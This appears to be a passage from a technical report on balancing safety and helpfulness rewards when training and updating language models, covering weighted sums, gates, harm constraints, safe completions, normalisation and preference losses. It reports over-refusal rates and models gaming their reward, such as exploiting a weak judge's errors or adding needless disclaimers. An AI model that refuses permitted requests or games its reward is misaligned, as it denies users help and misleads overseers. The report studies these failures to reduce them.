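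Beam then learned from the alignment teacher and from a second teacher trained for coding and reasoning, by matching their probabilities for each next word. This step reversed much of the change. Refusals of harmful requests fell by 4.4% and answers to harmless ones rose by 9.9%. If each percentage is relative to the stage before, the two steps left Beam with about 3.5% more correct refusals and 1.6% fewer correct answers than after supervised fine-tuning. Reflection saw the same pattern in several training rounds, so a developer who tests only the teacher may correct for over-refusal that a later step would have removed.

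The size of the teacher also made a large difference. In early experiments, the company increased it from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters and kept the data and training recipe the same. Over-refusal fell by 48.7% in relative terms, while the pass rate on harmful requests fell by 3.1%. A model passes when it refuses a harmful request or helps with a safer goal instead, so the larger teacher gave slightly less protection. Some of the additional failures may have been harmless, because an answer that leaves out the dangerous details still fails.

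The larger teacher refused less and probably also distinguished the requests better. For example, if over-refusal started at 30% and the pass rate at 90% (both invented rates), these changes would raise the separation from about 1.8 to 2.2. The same data produced a different balance in a model of a different size, so a developer who chooses the share of safety data on a small model will probably need to adjust it again on the full-sized one.

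## Combining several reward signals

A developer who has labelled helpfulness and safety separately has at least two scores for every reply, and other graders may add scores for accuracy, tone or length. Reinforcement learning usually needs a single number, so the developer needs a rule for combining the scores. That rule determines how far a gain in one quality can offset a loss in another, so the same data and reward models can produce an overly cautious model or an unsafe one, depending on the rule.

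### Weighted sums

The simplest rule multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results:

$$r(x,y)=\sum_k w_k\,r_k(x,y)$$

Here $r_k(x,y)$ is the $k$-th score of reply $y$ to prompt $x$, and $w_k$ is its weight. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) describes this as a standard approach for training with GRPO. Some developers don't tune the weights. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) mentions a system that scored politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety and gave each a weight of 1. The survey *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that all such methods have to keep any one component from dominating training, which can happen when the scores have different scales.

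When reward signals are summed, a developer can easily add another to correct a particular fault. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI graded replies for sycophancy and used the grade as a reward signal in training GPT-5. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the faster of the two main GPT-5 models scored 0.052 on an offline test of sycophancy, where lower is better, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early tests with live users, sycophantic replies were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, so the new signal may not account for all of the improvement.

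Choosing the weights is harder. Suppose a model gets a harmful request and a harmless one that resembles it. For both, an answer scores 2 points higher than a refusal on helpfulness. On safety, a refusal scores 3 points higher than an answer for the harmful request and, because of an error in the safety model, 1 point higher for the harmless one. The table uses the formula for the best policy, with $\beta=1$, a helpfulness weight of 1 and a reference model that answers half the time.

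| Safety weight | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 18% |
| 1 | 27% | 27% |
| 2 | 2% | 50% |
| 4 | under 0.1% | 88% |

Raising the safety weight reduces one error but increases the other. Multiplying both weights by four would cut both errors to 2%, but it has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by four, so the policy would move much further from the reference model, to replies on which the scores are less reliable. To compare balances between safety and helpfulness, a developer should therefore keep the sum of the weights fixed and vary only their ratio.

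In a practical sweep, the developer starts every run from the same checkpoint, doubles the ratio from run to run, and measures both errors on the same prompts. The developer then discards any ratio that does worse than another on both errors, tries a few ratios between the remaining ones, and repeats the best run with a different random seed. If no ratio is acceptable, the developer needs to improve the reward models or the data.

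Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, tried seven fixed weights for harm, from 0.01 to 100, on a 7-billion-parameter model. Weights of 5 or more favoured safety to the detriment of helpfulness, and weights of 0.5 or less did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 improved both, but by less than a method that adjusts the weight during training, described below.

Changing a reward's weight can also have little effect if one quality is much easier to achieve than another. In *GDPO*, researchers at Nvidia trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and one for staying under 4,000 tokens. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often replies exceeded the limit. Only cutting it to 0.25 clearly did. Refusing is an easy way to be safe, so a developer who lowers the weight on safety may likewise see little change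 in refusals.

An update meant to fix only safety may still need a reward for helpfulness. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) tested a safety-only reward, a judge model's estimate of the probability that a reply was safe. Attacks on the trained models succeeded much less often, but all 15 saved versions of the Llama model lost to the original on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness. Adding a helpfulness reward on benign and general prompts prevented most of this loss of helpfulness. Llama then beat the original in 59% of comparisons in one run and 53% in another, although a Qwen model still did worse than its original. In three of the four runs with the combined reward, attacks succeeded no more often than with the safety-only reward. Converting the judge's probability to a yes or no made the training less effective, so a developer with a graded safety score should keep it graded.

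Even with well-chosen weights, a high helpfulness score can offset a low safety score. If the helpfulness score has no upper limit, a sufficiently detailed answer to a dangerous question can outscore a refusal at any fixed weight. The average reward over all replies may hide this, so a developer should read the replies with the highest total rewards.

### Gates

A gate prevents that exchange by letting only one score count at a time. Meta used one for its Llama 2 chat models, as *Llama 2* (2023) describes:

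$$R_c(x,y)=\begin{cases}R_s(x,y) & \text{if prompt } x \text{ is tagged as risky, or } R_s(x,y)<0.15\\[2pt] R_h(x,y) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The safety score $R_s$ and the helpfulness score $R_h$ both run from 0 to 1. Meta used only the safety score for prompts it had tagged as likely to elicit unsafe replies, and for any answer whose safety score fell below the cutoff. In all other cases it used only the helpfulness score. A slightly lower safety score therefore did not reduce the reward for an answer to an untagged prompt about soup, provided the score did not fall below the cutoff. Helpful detail did not increase the reward for a dangerous answer to a tagged prompt.

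The cutoff was fairly precise but missed many unsafe replies. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the replies that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, but these made up only 55% of all unsafe replies. If the same rates held in training, the gate would have scored 45% of unsafe replies to untagged prompts on helpfulness alone.

The gate excludes helpfulness from the reward on tagged prompts. If a tag covers a harmless question about poisons, a refusal can score at least as high as a good answer. The resulting over-refusals cluster in the tagged topics, so a developer can look for them by comparing refusal rates on tagged and untagged harmless prompts.

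The gate can also misrank replies because it compares scores from two different models. Suppose a prompt has no tag, a harmful answer scores 0.14 for safety, and a polite refusal scores 0.95 for safety and 0.05 for helpfulness. Training favours the harmful answer, because its safety score is below the cutoff and becomes its reward, while the refusal passes the cutoff and is rewarded only for its helpfulness. Meta rescaled the combined scores before training, which balanced them against the KL penalty but did not change their order. A developer can avoid the problem by giving every reply below the cutoff the lowest possible score.

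*GDPO* tests a gate of that kind, which awards one score only when another is high enough:

$$\tilde r_{\text{easy}}=r_{\text{easy}}\cdot\mathbf{1}\big[r_{\text{hard}}\ge t\big]$$

The factor $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the score for the harder quality reaches a threshold $t$, and 0 if it doesn't.

In the mathematics experiment, a reply now earned the brevity reward only if its answer was correct. With each reward normalised separately, accuracy on AIME, a set of competition problems, rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of replies over the length limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Changing the weight on the brevity reward also had a steadier effect than before.

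The general advice is to make the easy reward depend on the hard one. For a chat model, this could mean that a reply to a harmless prompt earns safety points only if it addresses the request, and a reply to a harmful prompt earns helpfulness points only if it is safe. *GDPO* tested tool use, mathematics and code, but not this application to refusals.

### A limit on harm

A fixed weight sets the price of harm and leaves the amount to training. A constraint does the opposite: the developer sets a limit on harm, and training finds the price that keeps the policy within it. Dai and colleagues brought this idea to RLHF in 2023. They trained a reward model $R$ for helpfulness and a separate cost model $C$ for harm, and stated the goal as

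$$\max_\theta\;J_R(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\theta)\le 0$$

$$J_R(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big],\qquad J_C(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big]+d$$

where both averages are over the policy's own replies. The cost model learned from comparisons of which reply was more harmful and from labels that marked each reply as safe or unsafe. The labels put the boundary between safe and unsafe at a cost of zero. The limit $d$ sets how far on the safe side of that boundary the average reply must be.

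To train under the constraint, the method uses a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, a price for harm that changes as training goes on:

$$\min_\theta\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\big[-J_R(\theta)+\lambda\,J_C(\theta)\big]$$

At any moment the policy is training on a weighted sum, with weight $\lambda$ on harm. After each step of policy training, the multiplier changes too:

$$\ln\lambda_{\text{new}}=\ln\lambda+\alpha\,\lambda\,J_C$$

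In the third round of training, the team used $\alpha=0.04$ and $d=3$, and started with $\lambda=1$. Suppose the average cost is −1. The average reply is safe, but not by the required 3 points, so $J_C=-1+3=2$. Then $\ln\lambda_{\text{new}}=0+0.04\times1\times2=0.08$, and $\lambda$ rises to about 1.083. If the average cost stays at −1, the next step raises $\lambda$ to about 1.18. If the average cost had been −4 at the first step, $J_C$ would have been −1 and $\lambda$ would have fallen to about 0.96, giving helpfulness slightly more influence. The team also divided the combined loss by $1+\lambda$, so that an increase in $\lambda$ would shift the balance towards safety without making the whole update larger.

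Over three rounds, the share of harmful replies on the evaluation set fell from 53.08% for the original model, Alpaca-7B, to 2.45%. In human pairwise comparisons, the model's Elo rating rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, these gains correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons against the original. The constraint was not the only reason for the improvement, because the original model was weak by today's standards and, from the second round, the researchers also trained on prompts that had successfully attacked the current model.

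The limit applies to the average cost, which can hide rare but serious harm. If 90% of replies have a cost of −5 and 10% have a cost of +10, the average is −3.5, which satisfies a limit of −3 even though one reply in ten is harmful. A developer should therefore report the share of replies with a cost above zero, and the worst of them, along with the average. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that the original method doesn't formally guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and replaces it with a version that guarantees this with a stated probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the trade-off while the model is writing, without changing its parameters, which may suit a developer who can't retrain.

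A limit on harm alone also does nothing to prevent over-refusal, except through the helpfulness reward. *Safety as a Budget* (2026) sets a second limit for this, in training models that accept images:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\in\mathcal{H}}[p_h]\le\varepsilon_h,\qquad \mathbb{E}_{x\in\mathcal{B}}[p_r]\le\varepsilon_r$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ and $\mathcal{B}$ are sets of harmful and benign prompts, $p_h$ is the probability that the reply gives real help with harm, and $p_r$ is the probability that it declines or deflects. Each limit has its own multiplier. The dataset labels each prompt as harmful or benign, and the scorer judges only the reply. This is sensible because models asked to judge the prompt tend to flag benign requests, and a reward based on their judgements would push the policy towards refusing everything.

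Two limits can be impossible to meet at once. In the threshold model, a policy whose harmful and benign scores are 2 standard deviations apart can't bring both error rates below 15.9%. Getting both to 10% requires a separation of about 2.6 standard deviations. If the developer sets both limits at 10% anyway, training will push in both directions and both multipliers will keep rising. This pattern means that no balance of rewards will be enough, and the policy needs to learn to distinguish harmful from benign requests better.

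### Safe completions

The methods so far don't specify what a good reply to a borderline request looks like. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI changed its approach to such requests for GPT-5. Its earlier model, o3, had learned to decide from the prompt whether to comply or refuse. When a prompt asked for the current, battery and wiring needed to ignite a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, o3 gave full specifications. It refused a slightly different prompt that asked for the same information but began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance".

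For GPT-5, the reward depended on what the reply contained:

$$r=h\cdot s$$

The safety score $s$ is 1 if the reply fully complies with OpenAI's policy, 0 if it clearly or severely violates it, and in between for minor violations. The helpfulness score $h$, also between 0 and 1, is high if the reply does what the user asked or serves the user's underlying goals with safe alternatives and a well-explained refusal.

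The table gives invented scores for three replies to the pyrotechnics question. GPT-5's actual reply was the third type. It withheld the specifications, pointed to professional standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers.

| Reply | Helpfulness $h$ | Safety $s$ | Product $h\cdot s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full specifications | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
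| Standards, data sheets and a checklist | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

Partial help gets the highest reward by a wide margin because it does reasonably well on both helpfulness and safety. When the two scores are multiplied, extra helpfulness adds less reward the more harmful a reply is, and none when $s=0$. Extra safety likewise adds little to a useless reply, so the policy can't get a high reward by refusing everything.

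OpenAI changed its written policy and its supervised fine-tuning to match. The fine-tuning examples trained the model to give three kinds of response: a direct answer, general guidance without operational detail, and a refusal with a brief reason and alternatives. Under the policy on wrongdoing, the model now considers whether a reply would materially lower the barrier to harm. For example, a user who asks how car thieves work can get a broad overview of well-known methods, but someone who states an intention to blow up a building gets a refusal even if the information they request is general.

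To compare this with refusal training, Yuan and colleagues trained two models similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one with each method and otherwise alike. Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy then judged the models' replies to 2,000 prompts from ChatGPT users about illicit behaviour. The researchers also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, but those two models differed in many other respects.

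| Comparison | Rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Matched model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Matched model, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The matched pair, which is the better evidence, shows a large gain in helpfulness with no loss of safety on these prompts. Mistakes also became less severe. The share of replies that reviewers rated clearly unsafe fell by a third in the matched comparison and by half between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking.

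Helpfulness on malicious prompts, which an automatic grader scored from 1 to 4, rose by more than 1 point. The scale gives a flat refusal 1 and concrete alternatives 3, so it largely favours the style that safe completions train, and the rise is less impressive than it sounds. The grader also rated the matched safe-completion model slightly less safe than the refusal-trained one on malicious prompts about illicit activity, though the additional failures were probably minor.

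In the released product, OpenAI found that the faster GPT-5 model was significantly safer than GPT-4o on illicit requests, which it credited to safe completions. But the model did significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation, although OpenAI's reviewers judged the sexual exploitation violations to be minor.

The product depends heavily on accurate scores. If a bare refusal earns no credit for helpfulness, it scores 0, the same as a fully harmful answer, and training does not favour the refusal. Credit for indirect help is therefore essential on requests that the model must decline.

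On harmless requests, a mistakenly low safety score can give a complete answer less reward than a vague one. If a complete answer gets $h=0.95$ but only $s=0.5$, its reward is 0.475, while a vague answer with $h=0.5$ and $s=1$ gets 0.5. The result would look like GPT-5.2's reply to the archer, although the resemblance doesn't establish what caused that reply. The developer should therefore count both refusals and partial answers to harmless requests.

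### Normalising each score first

Scores with very different spreads need rescaling before any of these rules for combining them can work as intended. *GDPO* applies GRPO's normalisation to each reward separately and then adds the results, instead of normalising the total.

The difference matters when one score has a wide range. Suppose a policy writes four replies to one prompt, and graders score each reply's helpfulness from 0 to 10 and its safety as 0 or 1. The helpfulness scores have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2.55, and the safety scores have a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.43.

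| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Plain sum | Sum normalised by GRPO | Helpfulness normalised | Safety normalised | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1 | 9 | +0.99 | +0.78 | +0.58 | +1.36 |
| B | 9 | 0 | 9 | +0.99 | +1.18 | −1.73 | −0.55 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 4 | −1.21 | −1.18 | +0.58 | −0.60 |
| D | 4 | 1 | 5 | −0.77 | −0.78 | +0.58 | −0.21 |

Under a plain sum, A and B tie at 9, so GRPO reinforces an unsafe reply exactly as strongly as a safe one that is nearly as helpful. After separate normalisation, training favours A and discourages B. (These figures use the population standard deviation. The sample version, which *GDPO* uses in its own examples, gives about +1.18 and −0.48.)

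B still ranks slightly above C, which is safe but not very helpful. Normalising gives the two scores comparable influence, but it doesn't determine how much safety should matter. Doubling the safety weight after normalisation lowers B's score to −2.29, well below the other three. The weights are then easier to interpret because they no longer compensate for different scales.

A final step rescales the totals across the whole training batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger. Without this step, training occasionally failed. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model tested on tool use averaged 32.8% accuracy and used the correct format 80.7% of the time with separate normalisation, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO. When the only change to GRPO was leaving out its division by the standard deviation, accuracy was 29.3% and the model never used the correct format.

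Normalising each score separately causes a problem when all the replies are nearly equal on one score. Suppose four replies to a harmless question get safety scores of 0.99, 0.98, 0.99 and 0.98. The standard deviation is 0.005, so the normalised scores are +1 and −1. A difference that probably means nothing now counts about as much as a real difference in helpfulness. If the safety model gives slightly higher scores to replies with disclaimers, the policy will learn to add disclaimers to replies that were already safe. A developer can guard against this by setting a minimum value for the standard deviation, and can detect it by checking whether the safety score still affects training on prompts where every reply is safe.

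Rescaling also cannot fix a score that measures the wrong thing. *CorrGRPO*, which normalises rewards in a related way, warns that its method does not correct biased or misspecified rewards.

### Separate rewards for reasoning and answer

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a single reward for the whole text can't be set differently for the two parts. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) gives the reasoning and the answer separate rewards that compete with each other.

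The researchers had found that safety-trained models seldom used their reasoning to weigh up a request. On 1,000 harmful prompts, four open models rarely reasoned about what a harmful response would involve, and when they did, their answers tended to be harmful too. The researchers wanted a model that could explore a harmful interpretation far enough to recognise it and then abandon it, since this might also help the model find the harmless interpretation of an ambiguous request.

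On harmful prompts, the words of the reasoning $z$ and the answer $y$ therefore earned different rewards:

$$r_{\text{reasoning}}=\min\big(M(z),\,0.3\big),\qquad r_{\text{answer}}=1-M(y)$$

$M$ is the highest harmfulness score a moderation tool gives the text in any category. Harmful reasoning raised the reward up to a cap, and a harmful answer lowered it. On harmless prompts, the whole text earned a reward for helpfulness.

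Adding the two rewards and applying the total to the whole text failed. The answers soon became as safe as the reward could make them, while the reasoning kept getting more harmful. The harmful reasoning spread to harmless prompts, where answers became less helpful. The team then skipped texts whose answers already had the highest safety score, but this made the reasoning less harmful, which defeated the purpose. Training worked when the reasoning and the answer each had their own reward and normalisation.

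The resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model, SEAR, scored 0.930 on a combined measure of resisting attacks and answering harmless prompts. A model trained with the same helpfulness reward, but with a safety reward for the answer only, scored 0.892. One trained with both rewards applied to the whole text scored 0.910, about the same as an earlier 7-billion-parameter model at 0.909. SEAR also gave slightly safer answers when an attacker wrote the first few sentences of its reasoning, scoring 0.901 for safety on one test, against 0.894 and 0.869 for the other two methods.

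These gains are modest, and the combined score is a quadratic mean, which slightly favours models with uneven rates. Rates of 100% and 80% give 0.906, while 90% and 90% give 0.900, so a developer should look at the two rates separately. Deliberately harmful reasoning is also a liability if users can read it, or if the developer monitors reasoning for signs of trouble. For now, the method is better suited to research than to a routine update. Its failures also suggest that when two rewards apply to different parts of a reply, a single total may train neither part properly.

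### Building the balance into the preference loss

DPO and similar methods train directly on preference pairs, so they have no reward to add, gate or multiply. Developers who use them must balance safety and helpfulness through the pairs or the loss. Two methods do this with labels for which reply is more helpful and whether each reply is safe.

Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization*, begin by ranking four kinds of reply. A safe and helpful reply is best, followed by a safe but unhelpful one, then a harmful and unhelpful one. A harmful and helpful reply is worst, since good instructions make the harm more likely. Their method, BFPO, turns this ranking into a target for each pair:

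$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BFPO}}=\Big(d_\theta(y_h)-d_\theta(y_l)-\frac{g}{\tau}\Big)^2,\qquad g=\tfrac32 S_h-\tfrac12 S_l-\alpha$$

$y_h$ is the more helpful reply and $y_l$ the less helpful one. $S_h$ and $S_l$ are 1 if the corresponding reply is safe and 0 if not, and $d_\theta$ is the log ratio from the DPO loss. The constant $\tau$ scales the target, and the team set $\alpha=0.5$. A positive $g$ favours $y_h$ and a negative $g$ favours $y_l$.

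Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, edit the pairs instead and use the ordinary DPO loss, with an optional margin $\Delta$ that demands a wider gap whenever one reply is safe and the other is not:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SafeDPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[d_\theta(y_c)-d_\theta(y_r)\big]-\Delta\Big)$$

The two methods treat the four possible pairs as follows.

| More helpful reply | Less helpful reply | BFPO target $g$ | SafeDPO |
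|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | +1.0 | Keep the pair, add the margin |
| Safe | Safe | +0.5 | Keep the pair |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | −0.5 | Discard the pair |
| Unsafe | Safe | −1.0 | Swap the replies, add the margin |

Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 30,000 helpfulness pairs and 30,000 safety pairs. With ordinary DPO on this mixture, the model gave safe replies to 39.7% of harmful prompts and scored 14.7 for helpfulness on AlpacaEval. With BFPO, it gave safe replies to 95.2% and scored 13.3. Much of the safety improvement probably comes from the squared loss, since IPO, an older method with a similar loss, reached 89.8% and 13.2 on the same mixture. When the team set $\alpha$ to zero and stopped drawing equal batches from the two datasets, BFPO's safety fell to 88.8% and its helpfulness rose to 15.6.

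A second experiment is closer to updating a deployed model. The team further trained Zephyr, an existing chat model, on 1,500 harmful prompts to which it had given harmful replies. With BFPO, its share of safe replies rose from 62.9% to 88.8% and its helpfulness score on AlpacaEval rose from 11.0 to 14.4. With DPO, the share of safe replies rose only to 74.4%. AlpacaEval consists of ordinary instructions, so the helpfulness score doesn't measure whether Zephyr began refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous.

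Kim and colleagues did test for that. They object to limits on average harm because such limits permit some unsafe replies, and they prove that the ideal solution of their own objective gives unsafe replies zero probability. Real training only approximates the ideal, but on XSTest the results were strict:

| Training method | Over-refusal, 250 safe prompts | Harmless replies, 200 unsafe prompts |
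|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness | 0% | 14.5% |
| DPO without pairs whose chosen reply is unsafe | 0.4% | 26.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 3.2% | 84.5% |
| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% |

SafeDPO refused 31 safe prompts and gave no harmful replies, while Safe RLHF refused 8 safe prompts and gave 31 harmful replies. Most of the difference looks like a stricter threshold, but SafeDPO may also distinguish safe from unsafe prompts better. The threshold model gives it a separation of about 4.0, against 2.9 for Safe RLHF, if we count SafeDPO's perfect score as 99.75% and treat every harmless reply as a refusal. The second row suggests that cleaning old data by deleting pairs that reward unsafe replies may not be enough. It helped little here because the model still had too few examples of a safe reply beating an unsafe one.

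Human raters gave SafeDPO and Safe RLHF almost the same scores. On 100 questions, SafeDPO scored 0.943 for safety and 0.499 for helpfulness, and Safe RLHF scored 0.932 and 0.497. The model they both started from scored 0.43 for safety and 0.868 for helpfulness. Automatic judges had rated SafeDPO as more helpful than that starting model, and the researchers suspect that GPT-4 tends to rate safer replies as more helpful. A developer who relies on such a judge could mistake a more cautious model for a better one.

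### Choosing a method

No study has compared all these methods on the same model and data, so the choice depends mainly on what the developer can measure and which mistakes matter most. The methods also combine well. A developer might normalise each score, set a limit on over-refusal, and multiply the scores for requests that deserve partial help.

| Situation | Suitable method | Sign of failure |
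|---|---|---|
| A few reliable scores, and enough computing power for several runs | Weighted sum with a sweep | One error falls only as the other rises |
| A few forbidden topics that prompt tags identify reliably | Gate on the safety score | Refusals of harmless prompts in the tagged topics |
| One quality is much easier to achieve than another | Award the easy score only when the hard one is met | The hard score stays low, so the policy seldom earns either |
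| The developer can state acceptable rates of harm and over-refusal | Constraint with a multiplier for each limit | Both multipliers keep rising, or a safe average hides severe cases |
| Many requests deserve a partial answer | Product of helpfulness and safety | Vague or partial answers to harmless requests |
| Scores have very different spreads | Separate normalisation, then weights | More disclaimers on replies that were already safe |
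| Research on models that reason before answering | Separate rewards for reasoning and answer | Harmful reasoning on harmless prompts |
| Labelled pairs but no capacity for reinforcement learning | BFPO, or SafeDPO where any harmful reply is unacceptable | Refusals of harmless prompts that sound dangerous |

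## Keeping the new model close to the old one

Any rule for combining reward signals directly protects only the behaviour that those signals score. *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (Raj, Malik and colleagues, 2026) describes a loss in behaviour that the reward did not score. The team, at Gnani.AI, trained a 30-billion-parameter model for English and eight Indian languages. After one round of reinforcement learning, the model was fairly good at answering questions by quoting a few words from a supplied passage. In the next round, a judge model compared its replies. Within 20 steps, the trained model's score for overlap with the correct words fell from 50.4 to 17.7. The judge may have preferred longer answers, but the team did not test this.

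This happened despite a KL penalty towards the model from the previous round. Developers can add other anchors, such as old training data, the old model's weights or its replies, but every anchor also preserves the old model's faults.

### Choosing the reference model

The reference model for the KL penalty is usually the supervised fine-tuned model, as *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) confirms. In an update, that choice can erase behaviour the deployed model learned through reinforcement learning. Suppose reinforcement learning taught the deployed model to ask for missing details in response to 60% of vague requests, while the supervised model asked in only 5%. If the new reward scores asking and guessing equally, the best policy matches its reference, so it asks 60% of the time if the reference is the deployed model and 5% if it is the supervised one. Using the pretrained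 base model as the reference would preserve even less of the deployed model's behaviour, because the base model hasn't learned to answer questions.

A developer can also penalise drift from two models at once. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) derives the exact solution for several reference models. In the example, weighting both models equally would have the same effect as using a single reference model that asks 22% of the time.

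Using each release as the reference for the next protects recent gains but lets errors accumulate. In this report's first example, a reward model that scored declining one point too high raised the refusal rate from 10% to 23% with $\beta=1$. If the error persists, the next three updates raise the rate to 45%, 69% and 86%, even though each model stays close to its predecessor. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show more generally that the best policy after $i$ such rounds is the one a single round would produce with a penalty of $\beta/i$. A developer should therefore also compare each candidate with a fixed older release.

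Resetting the reference model during a run can still produce a better policy. When Ackermann and colleagues trained small models to summarise Reddit posts, regular resets raised one model's win rate against reference summaries from 62% to 78%. Lowering $\beta$ with a fixed reference model did not do as well. But on general instructions, resets made little difference to the two smaller models and reduced the largest one's win rate from 52.8% to 49.2%. These experiments measured the quality of new replies and did not test whether the models kept their old behaviour.

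Whether a tight penalty helps or hurts depends on how reliable the reward is. On school mathematics, a 0.5-billion-parameter model trained with exact checking of answers reached 52.1% without a penalty and 44.2% with one. When a weak judge model scored the answers instead, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that started at 37.5% rose to 55.5% with a penalty but fell to 1.9% without one, because it learned to exploit the judge's errors. Penalising the size of the training gradient instead gave better results in both cases (56.2% and 67.8%). But this doesn't pull the new model towards the old one, so it gives no direct protection to behaviour that the reward doesn't measure.

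A small KL divergence from the starting model is encouraging, but it can't replace tests of the behaviour itself, because findings differ on how well divergence predicts forgetting. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that divergence measured on the new task was a reliable predictor. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found only a moderate correlation of 0.52. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), the correlation was often negative on one of two datasets, though each estimate came from only six runs.

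### Replaying old data

Replay means mixing data from earlier updates into the new training run. Old preference pairs can preserve behaviour that the new pairs don't cover, but they also contain old labelling mistakes and reflect old rules. If the update is meant to make the model less preachy, the developer first has to remove or relabel old pairs in which the preachy reply was preferred.

Another option is to replay only the old prompts and train the new model to match the previous model's probabilities on them. *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that learned five subjects in turn. Without replay, it finished 6.2 points below a model that learned all five together. Limited replay closed 3.8 points of that gap.

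Replaying every earlier subject for seven steps at each stage worked better still, but it lowered the score on the newest subject compared with the limited version. The total number of replay steps also grows quickly, from 70 for five subjects to 315 for ten. A developer with many past updates will have to choose which behaviours to replay.

Training on general data does not reliably preserve a model's existing abilities. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck et al., 2026) measured what chat models lost after further training on legal or medical data. Replacing the legal data with the same amount of general data helped some abilities and harmed others. For example, models followed required output formats better but refused unsafe requests less reliably.

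### Averaging old and new weights

If the old and new models have the same architecture, a developer can average their parameters:

$$\theta_\lambda=(1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{old}}+\lambda\,\theta_{\text{new}}$$

Setting $\lambda=0$ gives the old model, and $\lambda=1$ gives the new one. A developer can test several values of $\lambda$ without further training.

Merging the old and new models usually produces a compromise. Thede and colleagues tried a related merging method on models after supervised fine-tuning. The more weight they gave to the old model, the less the merged model forgot and the less it gained on legal tasks. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, led to the same trade-off. Neither method can separate the changes the developer wanted from their side effects.

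Merging has produced better results in other work. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes research in which averaging a pretrained model with its instruction-tuned version improved both alignment and calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy). Merging can also help over a series of updates. After 14 updates, an 8-billion-parameter model in *Geometry Conflict* (2026) scored 0.629 on a knowledge test with a merging method, compared with 0.549 with plain fine-tuning.

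Averaging two models' parameters does not average their behaviour, and the merged model can be worse than either. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) reports that merging two 7-billion-parameter models produced one that often repeated words and never reached an answer. *Command A* (2025) calls merging "a coarse operation" and found that a little supervised fine-tuning afterwards significantly improved merged models. A developer who fine-tunes after merging has to repeat the regression tests on the final model.

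### Training on the old model's better replies

A more selective approach is to pull the new model back toward the old one only where it has become worse. Researchers had already tried to limit negative flips in classifiers, which are items that an old model gets right and a new one gets wrong. *FlipGuard* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to preference training. In one of its examples, the original model was asked "What are the toughest questions in the world?" and listed some, but after preference training it avoided a direct answer.

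It is harder to define a worse reply for chat than for a classifier, and FlipGuard uses two tests. With proximal policy optimisation (PPO), both models answer the same prompt, and the change counts as a regression if the reward model scores the old reply higher by more than a small margin $\epsilon$. DPO has no separate reward model, so FlipGuard instead checks whether the policy has become less likely than the old model to write the chosen reply ($d_\theta(y_c)<-\epsilon$). This can happen because the DPO loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected replies, so it can improve while both become less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further.

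When the test detects a regression, FlipGuard adds a term to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}-\gamma\,\mathbf{1}_A\,\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$ is the PPO or DPO loss, and $\mathbf{1}_A$ is 1 if the test detected a regression and 0 otherwise. The target $y$ is the old model's reply under PPO and the chosen reply under DPO. The added term trains the policy to make $y$ more likely. Its weight $\gamma$ was only 0.005 or 0.01 in the main experiments, because a large value would outweigh the preference training.

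Zhu and colleagues started from supervised fine-tuned models with 6 and 7 billion parameters. The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo judged each trained model's replies worse or better than its starting model's.

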